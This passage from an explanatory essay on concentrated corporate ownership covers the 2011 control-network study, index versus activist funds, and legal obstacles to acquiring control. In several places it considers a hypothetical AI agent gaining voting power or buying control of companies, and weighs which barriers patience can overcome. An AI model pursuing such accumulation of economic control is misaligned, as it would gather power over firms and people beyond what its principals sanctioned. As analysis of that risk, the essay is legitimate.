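where Cᵢⱼ is owner i's control of company j, vⱼ is j's own revenue and cⱼ is the revenue that j controls in other companies. If A controls B, which has revenue of $2 billion, and B controls C, which has $3 billion, A's total is $5 billion. They corrected the formula for loops of companies that own one another, which would otherwise count some revenue many times.

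They found that 737 owners, about 0.6% of the total, held 80% of the control over the multinationals' revenue. Many of the most powerful belonged to a core of about 1,300 companies, each of which owned part of every other, directly or through chains. Within that core, 147 companies held nearly 40% of all the control. About three quarters of the core were financial firms. Two other rules, which let minority shareholders keep some control, gave almost the same result.

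The main objection is that many of these firms held the shares for other people. Naked Capitalism's *Study Asserts World's Stocks Controlled by Select Few* (2011) pointed out that index fund managers care little how companies are run, that brokers hold shares in their own names for customers, and that custodians vote only as their clients instruct. The study's list of the top 50 supports this. Barclays came first, probably because it then owned one of the largest index fund managers, and the Depository Trust Company, which keeps shares on behalf of most of Wall Street, came 39th. The list also included Lehman Brothers, in 34th place, a year before it collapsed.

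Vitali and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that only 49 of the 737 were classified as mutual funds, and that institutions can influence managers in private conversations without voting against them. They claimed only that the top owners were in a position to exert control, and said nobody had shown whether the core had ever acted together. Many newspapers went further, but Faust (2014), in *Global Corporate Control*, objected that the study did not support the idea of a coordinated financial industry that runs the world's companies.

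The results also depend on the method. Mizuno and colleagues applied their voting index to 2016 ownership data for 49 million companies. By that measure, financial institutions had less power, and governments more, than earlier work had suggested. The 2011 figures are therefore good evidence that votes are much more concentrated than wealth, but weak evidence about who uses those votes.

If savers or companies let one AI agent decide how to vote their shares, the agent would have real power over companies without owning any shares itself.

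### Large owners that rarely lead, and small ones that do

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds, were together the largest owner in 88% of S&P 500 companies in 2015, though their stakes rarely went above 10%. In *Threat of Concentrated Corporate Ownership*, Amico (2020) cites a forecast by Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst that the three could cast as much as 40% of the votes in these companies within two decades. She adds that the resources the three managers devote to overseeing companies have not grown in proportion.

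Index funds have little reason to spend more on improving the companies they own. They compete mainly on low fees, and each fund holds every company in its index. If one fund pays to improve a company, rival funds that hold the same shares gain just as much without paying.

Activist funds, by contrast, buy a small part of a company, publish a plan for it and ask other shareholders to vote for their board candidates. In 2021 a new fund called Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because large index fund managers supported some of its candidates. Its stake cost roughly $40 million, and the company was worth about $250 billion.

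An honest agent with a strong forecasting record might be very good at this, since other shareholders would have reason to believe its predictions about a company. But like Engine No. 1, it could get only what the other shareholders also wanted, whereas a sole owner needs nobody's agreement.

### What a patient buyer cannot get past

A buyer who wants control of a company faces private obstacles first and then public ones. With unlimited patience, the buyer can overcome most of the private obstacles, but patience helps much less with competition law, the screening of foreign buyers, and limits on owning banks and media.

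A company's share price tends to rise once a buyer reveals a 5% stake. An honest buyer also has to state its plans truthfully and could not deny them the way Porsche denied its plans for Volkswagen. A patient buyer can wait for the excitement to fade before buying more.

Buyers of whole American companies commonly pay a control premium of 20% to 40% over the market price. An agent that pays $26 billion for a company worth $20 billion and changes nothing loses 23% of its money. An agent known for its forecasts may have to pay more, because owners can take its offer as evidence that the shares are underpriced, as in the no-trade theorem. It can wait for a crisis in which owners need cash, as Berkshire has often done, but one may not come.

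An American board can adopt a poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the buyer purchase new shares cheaply if the buyer's stake reaches a set limit, often 15%. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $100 each and the buyer owns 15. If the other shareholders buy one new share at $50 for each of their 85, the company takes in $4,250 and is worth $14,250, or about $77 for each of its 185 shares. The buyer's stake falls from 15% to 8% of the company and loses 23% of its value. Buyers therefore almost never trigger a pill. Instead, they ask shareholders to elect a new board that will remove it, which can take two annual meetings if only a third of the directors stand each year. This can work for a patient buyer if the other shareholders want to sell.

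**Mandatory bids.** In Britain and much of the European Union, a buyer that reaches about 30% of the votes must offer to buy everyone else's shares, usually at the highest price it has recently paid. In a $10 billion company, passing 30% could commit the buyer to spending another $7 billion. It can avoid the obligation by staying at 29.9%, which is often enough for control when the other shares are spread among many owners. The United States has no general rule of this kind.

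American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, and most large economies have similar rules. A buyer could wait years and still be refused permission to own all the railways. Berkshire rarely has this problem because it buys companies in unrelated industries. An agent could do the same, but it would own only one competitor in each industry. Buying smaller stakes in every competitor also carries some legal risk. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in rival coal companies to hold down output. A federal judge let most of the case proceed. The firms deny the allegation.

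**Foreign buyers.** Governments can block foreigners from buying companies that matter to national security, and they define national security broadly. President Biden stopped Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump allowed the purchase five months later, but only after the American government got a special share with veto rights. Mizuno and colleagues mention Philippine senators who feared that China could shut off their country's electricity, because a Chinese state company owns 40% of the grid operator. An agent's legal owner would be foreign in nearly every country, and each of those governments could block its purchases indefinitely.

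**Banks and media.** In the United States, a company that controls a bank generally may not also own ordinary businesses, and a shareholder can count as controlling a bank with well under 25% of the votes. Berkshire is by far the largest shareholder in American Express, with a stake worth $56 billion. Because of such rules, it has promised to remain passive and generally votes as the board recommends, so the stake gives it almost no control. Other rules limit how many television viewers one owner may reach and how much of a broadcaster foreigners may own.

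**Some owners will not sell.** Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with about an eighth of its shares, so nobody can buy the company without his consent. Waiting often works with founders, because their heirs may prefer cash after they die. Berkshire bought Bell Laboratories, a maker of rodent poisons owned by its founder's daughters, after its chief executive wrote to Buffett and suggested a sale. Buffett's own block of votes will also shrink following his death on 1 December 2026, because his shares are to go to charity over about ten years.

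Waiting does not work with an owner that never dies or needs the money, such as a state or a foundation. Some AI companies have owners or directors like this. Anthropic gave a trust with no financial stake in it the right to elect most of its directors, so an investor like Jane Street can make billions from Anthropic's shares without gaining control of the board.
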